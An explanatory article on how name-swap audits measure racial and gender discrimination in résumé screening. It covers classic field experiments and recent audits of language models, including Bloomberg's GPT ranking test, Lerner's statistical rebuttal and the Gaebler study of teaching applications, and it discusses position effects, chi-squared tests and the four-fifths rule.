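# Experimental controls in language-model résumé screening audits

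## How a name-swap audit works, and what field experiments taught (to 2022)

A name-swap audit tests for discrimination in the screening of job applicants. The auditor gives a decision-maker applications that are identical except for the names, and checks whether the outcomes differ by the race or gender the names suggest. Social scientists have run these audits on human employers for about fifty years, and more recently on large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT, which employers can use to read and rate résumés. The arithmetic is simple, but the design is more difficult, because a careless design can produce a gap when the names make no difference or hide one when they do.

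Suppose an auditor has a résumé for a customer-service job, listing a college degree and eight years of experience. The auditor puts the name Emily Walsh at the top, asks a model to rate the candidate from 0 to 100, and gets 82. The auditor then changes the name to Lakisha Washington, asks again, and gets 79. Because the résumé, job and question are the same, the three-point gap can come only from the name or from randomness in the model's answers. One such gap proves little, so a real audit repeats the swap over many base résumés (the texts before a name is added) and many names for each group, then averages the results.

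The auditor in this example gets both outcomes for the same résumé. That is impossible with human employers, because a recruiter who received one résumé under two names would notice. Each application has two potential outcomes, one under a white-sounding name and one under a Black-sounding name, but the experimenter observes only one of them. The experimenter therefore assigns names at random, so that strong résumés, good addresses and easygoing employers are, on average, equally common under both kinds of name. The difference between the two average outcomes then estimates the average effect of the name.

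In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues had a model rate 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district. Differences between the groups' ratings could have come from the model or from differences in the groups' qualifications. To separate the two, they made eight versions of every application, one for each combination of four races and two genders. They changed the name, pronouns and other signs of race or gender, and left the rest alone. Any average difference in ratings between the versions therefore could not have come from differences between the applicants.

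A name-swap audit measures the effect of a name, which is not the same as the effect of race. A name may also suggest social class, some readers will miss the racial signal, and people with racially distinctive names are not a random sample of their group. The audit also does not measure who gets hired once a company uses a model, because it includes no recruiter who can overrule the model and no real pool of applicants. If a screening system deletes names before it rates anyone, the audit will find no difference, however the system treats schools, postcodes or gaps in employment. For this reason Gaebler and colleagues regard the method as typically a conservative measure of disparate impact, the legal term for a practice that is neutral on its face but falls harder on one group.

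### From paired testers to paper applicants

Before economists in the United States took up fictitious résumés, they mostly used audit studies, in which a Black and a white tester applied for the same job. The testers were matched on age, build and manner and trained to interview alike. *Detecting Discrimination* (Heckman, 1998) collects results from three cities. In Washington, only the white tester got the job in 19.1% of 241 audits, and only the Black tester in 5.8%. In Chicago, the figures were 9.6% and 4.5% of 197 audits. In Denver, only the white tester got the job in 7 audits and only the Black tester in 12, but a single pair of testers accounted for 10 of those 12. Without that pair, the count is 7 to 2 in favor of white testers.

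In-person audits send matched pairs of testers to apply for the same jobs, but two people never match completely, the testers know what the study is about, and the cost of training them keeps the number of pairs small. These problems were one reason researchers moved to written applications. *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) avoided them with a correspondence experiment, which uses résumés from fictitious applicants. Between July 2001 and May 2002, the researchers sent 4,870 résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper ads in Boston and Chicago. Most ads received two higher-quality and two lower-quality résumés. The higher-quality ones had somewhat more experience, fewer employment gaps and extras such as a certificate or an honor. Within each quality level, the researchers randomly assigned a Black-sounding name to one résumé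 and a White-sounding name to the other.

They chose first names that were far more frequent in one racial group than in the other on Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979. They then asked people in public places in Chicago, 30 for each name, what race the name suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black names in the birth records, because many respondents did not read them that way.

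Résumés with white-sounding names drew callbacks 9.65% of the time and those with Black-sounding names 6.45%, a gap of 3.2 percentage points, or a ratio of 1.5. The ratio was nearly identical in the two cities. Bertrand and Mullainathan estimated that a white-sounding name raised callbacks as much as about eight extra years of experience. To check whether employers might be responding to class, they compared each name's callback rate with the education of mothers who gave their children that name, and found little relationship. They acknowledged that the experiment measured callbacks rather than job offers or wages, and that newspaper ads are only one route to work.

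The experiment also shows that only a small part of such data bears on the gap. No applicant received a callback for 83% of the ads. Employers favored the white-sounding names for 8.4% of ads and the Black-sounding names for 3.5%, and the gap comes entirely from the difference between those two shares.

Two decades later, Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) ran the same kind of test at a much larger scale in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, but they wanted to know which companies discriminate, so they applied to each one many times. They sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 large employers, aiming for 125 jobs per company, each in a different county. Each job received up to four pairs of applications, a day or two apart, with one distinctively Black and one distinctively white name in each pair. They combined first and last names to make about 500 full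 names for each combination of race and gender, and no company received the same name twice.

Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. The gap was 2.1 percentage points after adjustment for other applicant characteristics, region and the wave of the experiment. This is a relative gap of about 9%, far below the 50% in the earlier study, although the two studies differ less in percentage points. Most of the contrast comes from the base rate, since employers contacted applicants about three times as often in the later experiment. Comparing a model with "the human gap" is therefore ambiguous unless the comparison specifies relative or percentage-point terms.

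The racial gap also varied widely across companies. Kline and colleagues estimated that its standard deviation was 1.9 points, nearly as large as the average gap, and that the most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for almost half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. There was no significant average gender gap, but the standard deviation across companies was 2.7 points because some employers favored men and others favored women. Differences between first names within a group were too small to distinguish from chance.

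### Equal averages, unequal spreads

Using identical résumés does not remove every objection. The most serious, raised by James Heckman and Peter Siegelman in 1993 and repeated by Heckman in 1998, is that an audit can show discrimination where none exists and hide it where it does. This can happen because a callback depends on whether the applicant clears the employer's threshold, rather than rising in proportion to merit.

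Suppose an applicant's merit, as the employer judges it, is the sum of what the résumé shows and what it leaves out. Two groups have the same average merit and must meet the same threshold, and the employer penalizes neither. The groups differ only in how much judged merit varies. It follows a bell curve in both, with a standard deviation of 1.0 in group A and 1.2 in group B.

If the résumés are weak, the bar is above the average. When it is one unit above, 15.9% of group A passes against 20.2% of group B, because group B's wider curve has more people far out in its upper tail. If the résumés are strong, the bar is below the average. When it is one unit below, 84.1% of group A passes against 79.8% of group B, because the wider curve also has more people in its lower tail. When the bar is exactly at the average, half of each group passes. The same employer can therefore seem to favor B, favor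 A or be neutral, depending on the quality of the résumés the researcher wrote. The weak résumés would even fail the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb that flags possible adverse impact when one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's, because A's rate is about 79% of B's. With the strong résumés, B's rate is about 95% of A's, well above the threshold.

Neumark (2012), in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, wrote the problem as a formula and then found a partial way out. In slightly simplified notation, the chance of a callback is

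Φ((q + g − c) / s)

where q is the quality of the résumé, c the bar, s the spread for the applicant's group, and g any penalty the employer applies to that group (zero for white applicants, negative if the employer marks Black applicants down). Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the value in brackets. If every résumé in the experiment has the same quality, a lower callback rate for Black applicants could come from a negative g or from a different s, and no amount of data will separate the two.

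His remedy is to vary the quality. Raising q by some amount raises the value in brackets by that amount divided by s, so the same extra qualification has a weaker effect on callbacks in the group with the wider spread. The ratio of the two effects gives the ratio of the spreads, from which the penalty g can be calculated. This assumes that a qualification adds the same amount to perceived merit in both groups, which could easily be false, for instance if employers think less of the schools that Black applicants attended. If the résumés vary in several qualifications, the assumption can be at least partly tested, because it implies that the ratio should be the same for each one.

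Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumés came in two qualities, so Neumark could apply the method to their data. Better résumés had raised callbacks from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names, but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names, which Bertrand and Mullainathan interpreted as a smaller reward for Black applicants' credentials. In Neumark's model, a wider spread for Black applicants would produce the same pattern. He estimated that their spread was 1.15 to 1.37 times that of white applicants, depending on the specification. His estimate of the penalty was 5.4 to 8.6 percentage points, compared with about 3 in a conventional analysis. If so, the original experiment understated discrimination. But the estimates are imprecise. None of the spread ratios differed significantly from 1, and the standard error on the penalty was around 4 points, compared with 0.6 or 0.7 in the conventional analysis.

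In *Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?*, Neumark and Rich (2019) found only ten other studies, out of more than 80 field experiments since 2000, with the variation in quality needed for the correction. The housing results held up, but just over half of the labor-market estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. Some estimates probably lost significance because the correction greatly reduces precision, not because there was no discrimination.

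The objection limits how far the results generalize to other résumés, but it leaves the causal claim intact. If names were assigned at random and callbacks differed, the names caused the difference, whether employers penalized one group or assumed a different spread of unobserved quality within it. Neumark argues that a gap due to spread is largely an artifact of sending applicants of nearly the same quality, while real applicants vary widely, and that a penalty would affect applicants across that range. An auditor who tests a model with twenty uniformly excellent résumés faces the same problem.

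### A model in the employer's place

Auditing a model removes some of the constraints of a field experiment. Bertrand and Mullainathan could send only as many résumés as each week's new job ads allowed. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) applied the design of Kline and colleagues to 14 language models and submitted 48,048 applications to each for the race comparison alone, or more than 670,000 across all 14. (They quote the gap found by Kline and colleagues as 1.6 percentage points; the published article has 2.1.) Because the model retains nothing from the previous application, the auditor can also submit exactly the same text under both names and compare the two answers directly, as in the example of Emily Walsh and Lakisha Washington.

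An auditor can also put two or more résumés into a single request and ask the model to choose among them, whereas a researcher running a field experiment cannot control who else has applied. Comparing candidates side by side is closer to how a recruiter draws up a shortlist, but it introduces a new source of error called the position effect, in which a résumé's place in the list changes the candidate's outcome.

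The auditor also writes the prompt, the instruction that the model receives along with the documents. An employer in a field experiment already has a job to fill and a way of filling it, but a model has only what the auditor supplies. Gao and colleagues told each model that it was a human-resources hiring manager screening an application, and required a one-word reply. The gaps they found apply to models given that instruction, and might differ under another.

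Model trials are cheap, but ten thousand answers from one model all come from one decision-maker, whereas Kline and colleagues sent applications to more than 11,000 jobs at 108 companies. The model's answers can show very precisely how it treats those résumés, but not how ten thousand employers or other models would. Even one model's answers overlap in the information they provide. Gao and colleagues set the temperature, which controls the randomness in word choice, to zero, so repeating a question should only return the same answer. Their 24,024 pairs came from 6,006 job postings, four pairs to a posting, and pairs that share a posting are likely to share its peculiarities.

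Because of that overlap, the gaps within a posting may be correlated. If their correlation is r, the variance of the average gap is 1 + 3r times what it would be for independent pairs. At r = 0.5, the 24,024 pairs would provide about as much information as 9,600 independent ones. Gao and colleagues accounted for this by resampling whole postings to compute their margins of error, and found that it changed none of their main conclusions. Gaebler and colleagues did the equivalent by grouping all versions of each real application.

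Audits of language models use four formats. In the scoring format, the model receives one résumé and returns a number, such as the ratings from 1 to 5 that Gaebler and colleagues collected. In the yes/no format, it also receives one résumé but answers whether the candidate should advance, as in Gao and colleagues' audit. In the ranking format, it receives several résumés and puts them in order. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) used a text-matching model to rank candidates against a job description and measured how far they moved when one demographic detail changed. In the pairwise format, the model receives two résumés and picks one, or declares a tie if the instructions allow it. A pairwise comparison that doesn't allow ties is called a forced choice.

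The format also determines the threshold for passing. A yes/no answer depends on a threshold the auditor cannot observe, so the unequal-spread objection applies in full. Scores are easier to handle because the auditor can compare averages before anyone sets a threshold, and Neumark notes that the problem is simpler for continuous outcomes such as price quotes. The problem returns as soon as someone turns the scores into a shortlist. In a ranking, the threshold depends on the number of interview places and the other candidates, and in a pairwise comparison it is the other résumé.

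## Ranked lists, 2023 to spring 2024: shuffled order and random variation

In March 2024, the Bloomberg journalists Leon Yin, Davey Alba and Leonardo Nicoletti published *OpenAI's GPT Is a Recruiter's Dream Tool. Tests Show There's Racial Bias*, a name-swap audit of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They had the models rank eight résumés at a time and reported that GPT-3.5 favored some groups' names by enough to fail the usual benchmarks for job discrimination.

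Aline Lerner of interviewing.io, a company that sells practice interviews to software engineers, disagreed in *Refuting Bloomberg's analysis*. She argued that the journalists had never checked whether chance could explain their numbers, and that in most cases it could. She based this on the results that Bloomberg had posted online.

### Eight résumés, 800 names

The journalists took real job descriptions from Fortune 500 companies for four roles: HR specialist, software engineer, retail manager and financial analyst. For each role, they had GPT-4 write eight nearly identical résumés, then edited them to give them all the same educational background, years of experience and last job title. They also removed the years of education and any objectives or personal statements. Some differences in wording remained, so the model could have ranked the résumés by something other than the names.

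The names came from voter and census data. At least 90% of Americans with each name were of the same race or ethnicity. There were 100 names for each of eight groups: Asian, Black, Hispanic and white men and women. With 100 names per group, one name that the model treated oddly could not account for a group's result. For each ranking, the journalists drew one name from every group, assigned the eight names to the eight résumés at random, shuffled the résumés and asked the model to rank them. They did this about 1,000 times per job.

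They mainly measured how often each group's name ranked first. Chang (2024), in *Tech@Work*, quotes them as saying that a model that treated the résumés equally would put each group first one-eighth (12.5%) of the time. This measure leaves out the other seven places in the ranking, although a real employer would probably interview more than one person.

### What shuffling achieves

Shuffling guards against the position effect. If the journalists had always listed the Asian woman first and the Black man last, a preference for the top of the list would have looked like a preference for Asian women.

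The audit requires each group to appear about equally often in each position, and random shuffling comes close to this. Over 1,000 shuffles of eight résumés, each group appears first 125 times on average, give or take about 10. This balance doesn't require using every possible order, and 1,000 rankings can cover at most 2.5% of the 40,320 that exist. Names are also assigned to résumés at random, so each group gets the best-written résumé about 125 times.

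Shuffling also makes the 12.5% benchmark valid for a model with a strong position effect, so an auditor can test the counts against it without knowing how the model uses position. If a model ignores names and always picks the first résumé, every group has a one-in-eight chance of winning each ranking, because the shuffle is equally likely to put any group first. The same is true if the model always prefers one particular résumé, because the names are assigned to the résumés at random.

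A strong position effect can hide a real gap. Suppose position decides 80% of the rankings and names decide the rest, and one group wins 20% of the rankings decided by names instead of 12.5%. The group's overall share is 0.8 × 12.5 + 0.2 × 20, or 14%. The preference shrinks from 7.5 points to 1.5, so the auditor needs far more rankings to detect it.

Shuffling résumés across trials does not help an applicant whose résumé is badly placed in the one list an employer submits. As a remedy, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Found in the Middle*, shuffled the same list repeatedly, kept the instructions fixed, and computed the single ranking closest to all the rankings the model returned. On sorting and passage-ranking tasks, this improved GPT-3.5's scores by as much as 18%, which gives some idea of how much the list order had lowered them.

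Bloomberg instead drew new names for each trial. Its figures therefore describe how the model treats a group on average, but don't show whether it would rank the same eight people the same way twice. Recent work on recommender systems suggests that consistency needs its own test. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, found that measures of consistency can diverge from measures of how evenly a model treats positions overall. A model could give top rankings to items from each position equally often and still reverse its preference between two items when their order changes.

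### What Bloomberg found

The widest published gap was for the financial analyst job. Bloomberg's entry for the Online Journalism Awards, *Uncovering bias in two leading AI systems*, reports that names distinct to Asian women came first more than twice as often as those distinct to Black men. Best of AI's *ChatGPT isn't free of racial bias in job hiring* (2024), a summary of a Business Insider story, gives 17.2% for Asian women and 7.6% for Black men. The summary doesn't name the job, but the ratio of 2.3 is consistent with the analyst result. ZDNET's *4 ways AI is contributing to bias in the workplace* reports that Asian names, men's and women's combined, came first 32% of the time for the analyst job, against an expected 25%.

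For the software engineer job, the model ranked names distinct to Black women first 11% of the time, 36% less often than those of the best-performing group. It seldom ranked a man's name first for the HR and retail jobs, and for HR it ranked Hispanic women's names first nearly twice as often as those of any group of men. No group did badly in all four jobs, so an average across them would have hidden part of the pattern.

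OpenAI replied that results from its models out of the box might not reflect how customers use them, and that businesses could remove names before submitting résumés. It also said it prohibits the use of GPT for automated hiring decisions. The point about customer use is a fair criticism of the audit, since Bloomberg itself called the test a simplified version of a hiring workflow. Removing names would stop the model from reacting to them, but it could still react to other clues about an applicant's background.

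### Testing the counts against chance

Lerner objected that even an unbiased sorter would not put each of the eight groups first exactly 125 times in 1,000 rankings. One group might come first 112 times and another 128 times by chance. Before calling a difference bias, an auditor should work out how often chance alone would produce counts at least as uneven as those observed. Lerner used the chi-squared goodness-of-fit test, which here compares the observed counts with those expected if all eight groups were equally likely to come first.

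Suppose the eight groups come first 109, 115, 119, 123, 127, 131, 135 and 141 times, for a total of 1,000. The calculation starts by subtracting the expected 125 from each count, which gives −16, −10, −6, −2, 2, 6, 10 and 16. Squaring the differences stops the positive and negative ones from canceling, and dividing each square by 125 scales it to the variation expected in a count of that size. The sum is the test statistic:

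χ² = Σ (observed − 125)² / 125 = 792 / 125 ≈ 6.3

The auditor then compares 6.3 with the values that chance produces. The relevant distribution has seven degrees of freedom, because once seven counts are known, the eighth follows from the total. With no bias, the statistic averages 7 and exceeds 14.07 only 5% of the time. A value of 6.3 or more occurs in about half of all unbiased experiments, so the p-value is 0.50 and these counts give no reason to suspect the sorter of bias.

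The expected counts must come from the study's design and need not be equal. *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening* (2024), a ranking audit from the same months, compared a CV with a version that included disability-related items. It also used a chi-squared test to see which words GPT-4 used more often when explaining its choice. For most words, the expected number of mentions was the same for both CVs. For "DEI", the expected ratio was two to three, because the diversity section had two items in one CV and three in the other. In Bloomberg's audit, the random assignment of names and positions justifies equal expected counts.

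Lerner ran the test for each job and model and obtained these p-values:

| Job | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analyst | 0.0000 | 0.2034 |
| Software engineer | 0.4736 | 0.1658 |
| HR specialist | 0.0000 | 0.0617 |
| Retail manager | 0.2229 | 0.6654 |

(Her text gives 0.2442 for GPT-4 on the software engineer job, and she doesn't explain the difference.) At the usual significance threshold of 0.05, GPT-3.5 treated the groups differently for two of the four jobs, and GPT-4 did so for none.

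Her table supports Bloomberg more than her summary does. She wrote that there was no evidence of racial bias in Bloomberg's data, but the two GPT-3.5 values of 0.0000 are strong evidence that this model, which ran the free version of ChatGPT, responded to names. The reported shares for the analyst job support the same conclusion. Counts of 172 and 76 add 17.7 and 19.2 to the statistic, which brings it to almost 37 before the other six groups are included. A value that high would occur by chance about once in 200,000 experiments. However, the test can't separate the effect of race from that of gender because it compares all eight combinations of the two at once.

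### How an unbiased sorter fails the four-fifths rule

Chang links Bloomberg's figures to the four-fifths rule, a discrimination benchmark, and a share 36% below the best group's is clearly under the rule's 80% line. But the rule compares two rates without accounting for the number of observations behind them.

Under 29 CFR 1607.4(D), the US regulation that contains the four-fifths rule (reprinted in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, 2022), a difference that crosses the 80% line may not count as adverse impact if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant. A smaller difference may count if it is both statistically and practically significant. An auditor who checks only the ratio therefore misses the regulation's provisions on significance.

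The missing half matters a great deal in Bloomberg's design. In the worked example, the least-picked group came first 109 times and the most-picked 141 times, a ratio of 0.77. That fails the four-fifths rule, which requires at least 0.8, even though a chi-squared test showed no significant difference in the counts.

The example is typical. The highest and lowest of eight independent draws from a bell curve differ by 2.85 standard deviations on average. When eight groups share 1,000 first places at random, the standard deviation to use is the square root of 125, or 11.2 picks, so the most-picked group leads the least-picked by about 32 picks on average. An unbiased sorter would therefore typically have a worst-to-best ratio just under 0.78, and it would fail the rule in roughly two of every three experiments.

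Lerner reports that Bloomberg found bias in seven of the eight combinations of job and model, all except GPT-4 on the retail job. If the journalists used the four-fifths rule to identify bias, that count alone is weak evidence, because an unbiased sorter would fail the rule in about five of the eight combinations on average, and in seven or more about one time in six.

Part of the problem is that the best and worst groups are chosen after seeing the results. Two groups named in advance would differ by about 13 picks on average, for a ratio near 0.90. Counting only first places also makes the ratio unstable, because the selection rate is so low. Counting how often each group reached the top four would give a typical ratio between the best and worst groups of about 0.91, from the same 1,000 rankings. With first places alone, it takes about 3,000 rankings to bring the failure rate of an unbiased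 sorter down to 5%.

Adding a significance test to the rule helps only if the test accounts for how the groups were chosen. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) reports adverse impact when the ratio is below 0.8 and a test of the difference between two selection rates gives a z-score of at least 1.96. The groups with 141 and 109 first places have a z-score of about 2.2, so the unbiased example would be reported as adverse impact. The z-test assumes that the two groups were picked beforehand, whereas the chi-squared test compares all eight counts at once. The study does analyze each position separately, which is the right choice when the favored group changes with the job, as it did in Bloomberg's results.

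The ratio is still useful because it measures the size of a gap, which a p-value does not. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, found a ratio below 0.80 in only one of 34 comparisons. In that comparison, a hiring task, the model Sonnet selected white men's names 50.0% of the time and Black women's names 64.6%, a ratio of 0.774. The paper notes that the four-fifths rule "takes no view on sampling error" and so readily flags gaps in small samples, such as its own set of 24 invented profiles. A separate randomization test gave stronger evidence for this gap, which it still detected after correction for the number of comparisons.

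### The software engineer figures

Bloomberg's most quoted result fits Lerner's table worst. If Black women's names came first 11% of the time, 36% less often than the best group's, then the best group's share was 11 / 0.64, or about 17.2%. In 1,000 rankings, that is 110 and 172 first places, which add 1.8 and 17.7 to the chi-squared statistic. Even if the other six groups add nothing, the total is about 19.5, which gives a p-value of about 0.007 with seven degrees of freedom.

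Lerner gives a p-value of 0.4736 for GPT-3.5 on this job. That corresponds to a chi-squared statistic of about 6.6, so no group could have come first more than about 15.2% of the time.

Rounding can't explain the difference. If the true figures were 10.5% and 35.5%, the values within rounding range most favorable to Lerner, the statistic would still be about 15 and the p-value about 0.035. Bloomberg's sentence mentions only "GPT," but reading that as GPT-4 doesn't explain the difference either, because Lerner's two p-values for GPT-4 correspond to statistics of about 9 and 10.

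In a footnote, she adds that a sorter choosing at random would often put some group first just 11% of the time. That is correct, and the lowest group in the worked example came first 10.9% of the time. But the highest group's share, 17.2%, is surprising because it is four and a half standard deviations above the expected share.

One side may have made an error, or the two may have used different sets of rankings. Lerner wrote that she had asked Bloomberg for its data and an explanation of its findings, and that she would retract her criticism if she had missed something. Until someone reconciles both sets of figures with the raw counts, the software engineer result is poor evidence for either side. Both sets of figures support the analyst result.

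### What the GPT-4 results can rule out

Lerner concluded from her p-values that GPT-4 "does not show racial bias" for any of the groups, but a p-value above 0.05 means only that chance could plausibly have produced the counts. A modest bias might have produced them too.

The size of the gap an audit can detect depends on the number of rankings. An auditor can calculate the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true gap that a design would find with a stated probability, usually 80%. Suppose a model disfavors one of eight groups and treats the other seven alike. With 1,000 rankings and a chi-squared test at the 0.05 level, the group's true share would have to fall from 12.5% to about 8.5% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. If the share fell only to 11%, the test would miss the gap more than 80% of the time.

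Lerner acknowledged in another footnote that a sample of 10,000 might reveal a bias that 1,000 did not. With 10,000 rankings, the minimum detectable drop would be about 1.25 points. Her p-values for GPT-4 are also fairly low, with three of the four below 0.25. Combining the four p-values with Fisher's method gives about 0.11, which is weak evidence of some effect and does not justify declaring the model neutral.

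She also argued that ChatGPT was less biased than human recruiters. By her calculation, Black applicants in Bloomberg's data ranked first 1.5 percentage points less often than expected, while Kline and colleagues found a 2.1-point callback gap among large employers. But the base rates are very different, and the model did worse in relative terms. Its 1.5-point shortfall was 12% of the expected 12.5% rate, compared with a relative gap of about 9% for the employers. The outcomes also aren't equivalent, since an employer can call back every applicant but a ranking has only one first place.

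Lerner then ran her own test of whether GPT-4 could recognize good engineers. She gave it several thousand LinkedIn profiles of people who had practiced on her company's platform, asked it to score their coding from 1 to 10, and compared the scores with their interview performance. Overall, 47% had passed. The model's scores could separate them into two groups, with 45% and 50% chances of passing. On a standard measure of accuracy, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model reached about 0.55.

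The model also overestimated engineers from top schools and underestimated those without elite credentials. Interviewing.io has a commercial interest in the idea that résumés are a poor guide to ability, but its finding concerns a bias that Bloomberg's audit could not have detected, because the journalists gave all eight candidates the same educational background. A preference for elite schools would have affected every group equally.

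## Scoring one résumé at a time, 2024 to early 2025

Bloomberg's journalists had to shuffle their résumés because the model saw eight at once. At about the same time, several academic teams showed the model one résumé per request and asked for a numerical score. With no other candidates in the prompt, there was no order to shuffle and no position effect.

The position effect can be very large. *Fragile preferences*, a study of order effects, measured it in comparisons between a man and a woman. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, chose the woman 54.8% of the time, but it chose the candidate in its preferred position 92.8% of the time. Even with shuffling, the name can make a difference in few comparisons.

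A score also provides more information than a first-place ranking. With eight separate scores, the auditor can average by group and compare any two groups without new trials. Comparing averages avoids most of the unequal-spread objection, as long as nobody applies a cut-off.

This method doesn't test how a model compares candidates. A model that gives two people the same score may still rank one above the other when given both résumés. Some auditors therefore tested models with both direct scoring and ranking, as in *FAIRE* (Wen, Patil and colleagues, 2025).

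Of three 2024 audits that scored résumés one at a time, one used a few cleaned-up templates, another used real applications with the names replaced, and the third assembled résumés from randomly drawn parts.

### Fixed templates

Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Silicon Ceiling*, drew on Bloomberg's audit and also tested GPT-3.5, but did not ask it to rank the résumés. They took one sample résumé from an open database for each of ten occupations, ranging from mechanical engineer to nursing assistant. They removed locations and signs of race, adjusted the dates, and standardized the format. Career advisers at the University of Pennsylvania then checked that the jobs and skills were realistic for each occupation, and the researchers revised the résumés based on their comments.

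Each résumé appeared under 32 names, four for each combination of two genders and four racial groups (Asian, Black, Hispanic and white). The researchers asked the model for three scores from 1 to 100: a rating of the résumé against a job description, the likelihood that it would invite the candidate to an interview, and the likelihood that it would hire the candidate. Because GPT-3.5 can answer the same question differently each time, they asked each question 50 times for every pairing of résumé and name, which produced 48,000 scores.

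The researchers settled on 50 repetitions after a pilot in which the variance of the scores changed little after about 40. The pilot also tested whether the scores reflected how well a résumé matched the job. The researchers submitted a software developer's résumé for a developer job and a teaching job, and did the same with a biology teacher's résumé. All three questions produced higher scores when the résumé matched the job, although the interview and hiring questions separated matches from mismatches more clearly. Without this check, equal scores for every name could mean that the model gives nearly the same score to any document. The test is easy, though, and a model that passes it may still be unable to distinguish between two teachers of different ability.

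On the rating question, white names scored 1.14 points higher than Asian names, 0.91 higher than Black names and 0.75 higher than Hispanic names. The racial gaps on the other two questions were not significant. Women scored 0.28 points lower than men on the interview question, with a p-value of 0.052, just above the usual threshold for significance.

The evidence for a racial gap is weaker than the 48,000 scores suggest. The study made twelve main comparisons, counting three by race and one by gender for each question. A Bonferroni correction, which divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of comparisons, would lower the threshold to about 0.0042. Only the gap for Black names, with a p-value of 0.004, would pass, and narrowly. Armstrong and colleagues did not treat the 50 repetitions as 50 different applicants, which would have been a more serious mistake. Their statistical model gave each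 name its own random effect, so a gap between groups had to be large relative to the ordinary variation between names.

The researchers also wanted to compare the named résumés with a neutral baseline, so they ran extra trials with the word "anonymous" or "anonymized" in place of a name. The scores for the two words were quite different from each other and from those for the named résumés, and the researchers left these trials out of their analysis. The model apparently treated the placeholder as information about the candidate. An audit like this can therefore show that one group scores higher than another, but it can't easily show whether the model is raising one group's scores or lowering the other's.

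The main advantage of fixed templates is that every name appears on every résumé, so differences between the résumés cannot explain a gap in how the model treats the names. The weakness is that each occupation had only one résumé. Repeating a question 50 times cuts the random error in the average answer by a factor of about seven, but it does not show how the model would treat a weaker candidate for the same job.

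Having one résumé per occupation also makes it hard to compare occupations. Armstrong and colleagues report that scores were lower overall in occupations where most workers are women. The model could be scoring résumés lower because of the occupation itself, or those résumés may have been a worse match for their job descriptions. The study would have needed several résumés per occupation to distinguish these explanations.

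### Real applications with new names

Gaebler and colleagues used real applications, which are usually less tidy than résumés cleaned up for an audit. They obtained 1,373 applications for teaching jobs through a public records request and kept the 801 applicants who had provided a résumé and recorded video answers to interview questions. The researchers transcribed the answers with speech-to-text software. Of the 801 applicants, 67% were women, 45% were Black, 39% were white and 10% were Hispanic.

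For each application, the researchers gave the model the job requirements, the résumé and the interview transcript. They asked it to summarize the candidate's strengths and weaknesses, rate the candidate's professionalism, experience and fit from 1 to 5, and then rate on the same scale whether the district should hire the candidate. They analyzed only the hiring rating. They asked for the rest because models often give better answers when they write out an assessment first.

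Real documents contain many clues to identity besides the name. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues report in *Supplemental Material for “Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities”* that they removed titles, pronouns, colleges, addresses, mentions of a husband or wife, and explicit references to race or appearance. To create each of the eight versions of an application, they added a new name and matching pronouns, and replaced the college with one of three large Texas universities chosen at random. They replaced the college because a historically Black college or a women's college would have contradicted some of the new names.

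#### Checking what the model perceives

If a model rates all eight versions alike, race and gender may not affect its ratings, or it may have missed the signals. To check whether the models detected the signals, Gaebler and colleagues gave each one the altered applications and asked for the applicant's race and gender instead of a rating. In most cases, the answers matched the intended identity more than 90% of the time. Bertrand and Mullainathan had run a similar check with people in Chicago before sending out their résumés.

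The failures came mostly from three of the weaker models, Claude 2, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, which sometimes refused to answer or returned nonsense. When they did name a race and gender, they were usually right. The two Mistral models had smaller racial gaps than the others, but this result is harder to interpret because they often failed to answer the perception question, which makes it less certain that they detected race in every application they rated.

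Passing the check shows that a model can identify an applicant's race when asked, but not that it uses this information when rating a teacher. The check is therefore most useful for interpreting a null result, since a pass makes it less likely that the model rated applicants alike only because it could not identify their race.

#### What they found

Gaebler and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral in the April 2024 version of their study, and added GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the published version. The models generally rated women moderately higher than men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than white ones. The researchers estimate that these gaps would change hiring rates by a few percentage points, with the largest differences at the highest cut-offs.

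The researchers then varied the task to see whether the gaps depended on it. In one variation, the model saw only the résumé, since many employers have no interview at the first stage. In another, they replaced the racially diverse district with a mostly white one in West Virginia, in case the model was trying to match teachers to students by race. They also dropped the written summary, added an instruction to follow federal anti-discrimination guidance, and reworded the prompt four times by having GPT-4 translate it into another language and back. The gaps kept the same general pattern and varied only a little more than chance would explain. The researchers ran these variations only on GPT-3.5, so the results may not hold for the other models.

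The design is precise because each application serves as its own control. In early tests, the randomness in the model's answers came to about 0.5 points on the five-point scale. If that is a standard deviation, and each of the 6,408 altered applications gets one rating, the gender comparison has about 3,200 ratings on each side. The standard error of the gap is then

0.5 × √(2 / 3,204) ≈ 0.0125 points

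and the minimum detectable effect is about 2.8 times that, or 0.035 points. For two racial groups, with 1,602 ratings each, it is about 0.05. These figures assume that the name has the same effect on every application, and they would rise if it didn't. Even so, the researchers' own target of 0.1 points looks comfortable.

#### Clues that remain in the text

Redacted applications still contained many clues to applicants' race and gender, evidently including their jobs, hobbies and ways of speaking. Gaebler and colleagues trained a simple statistical model to predict race and gender from the application text, and it did very well with the original text and almost as well with the redacted text.

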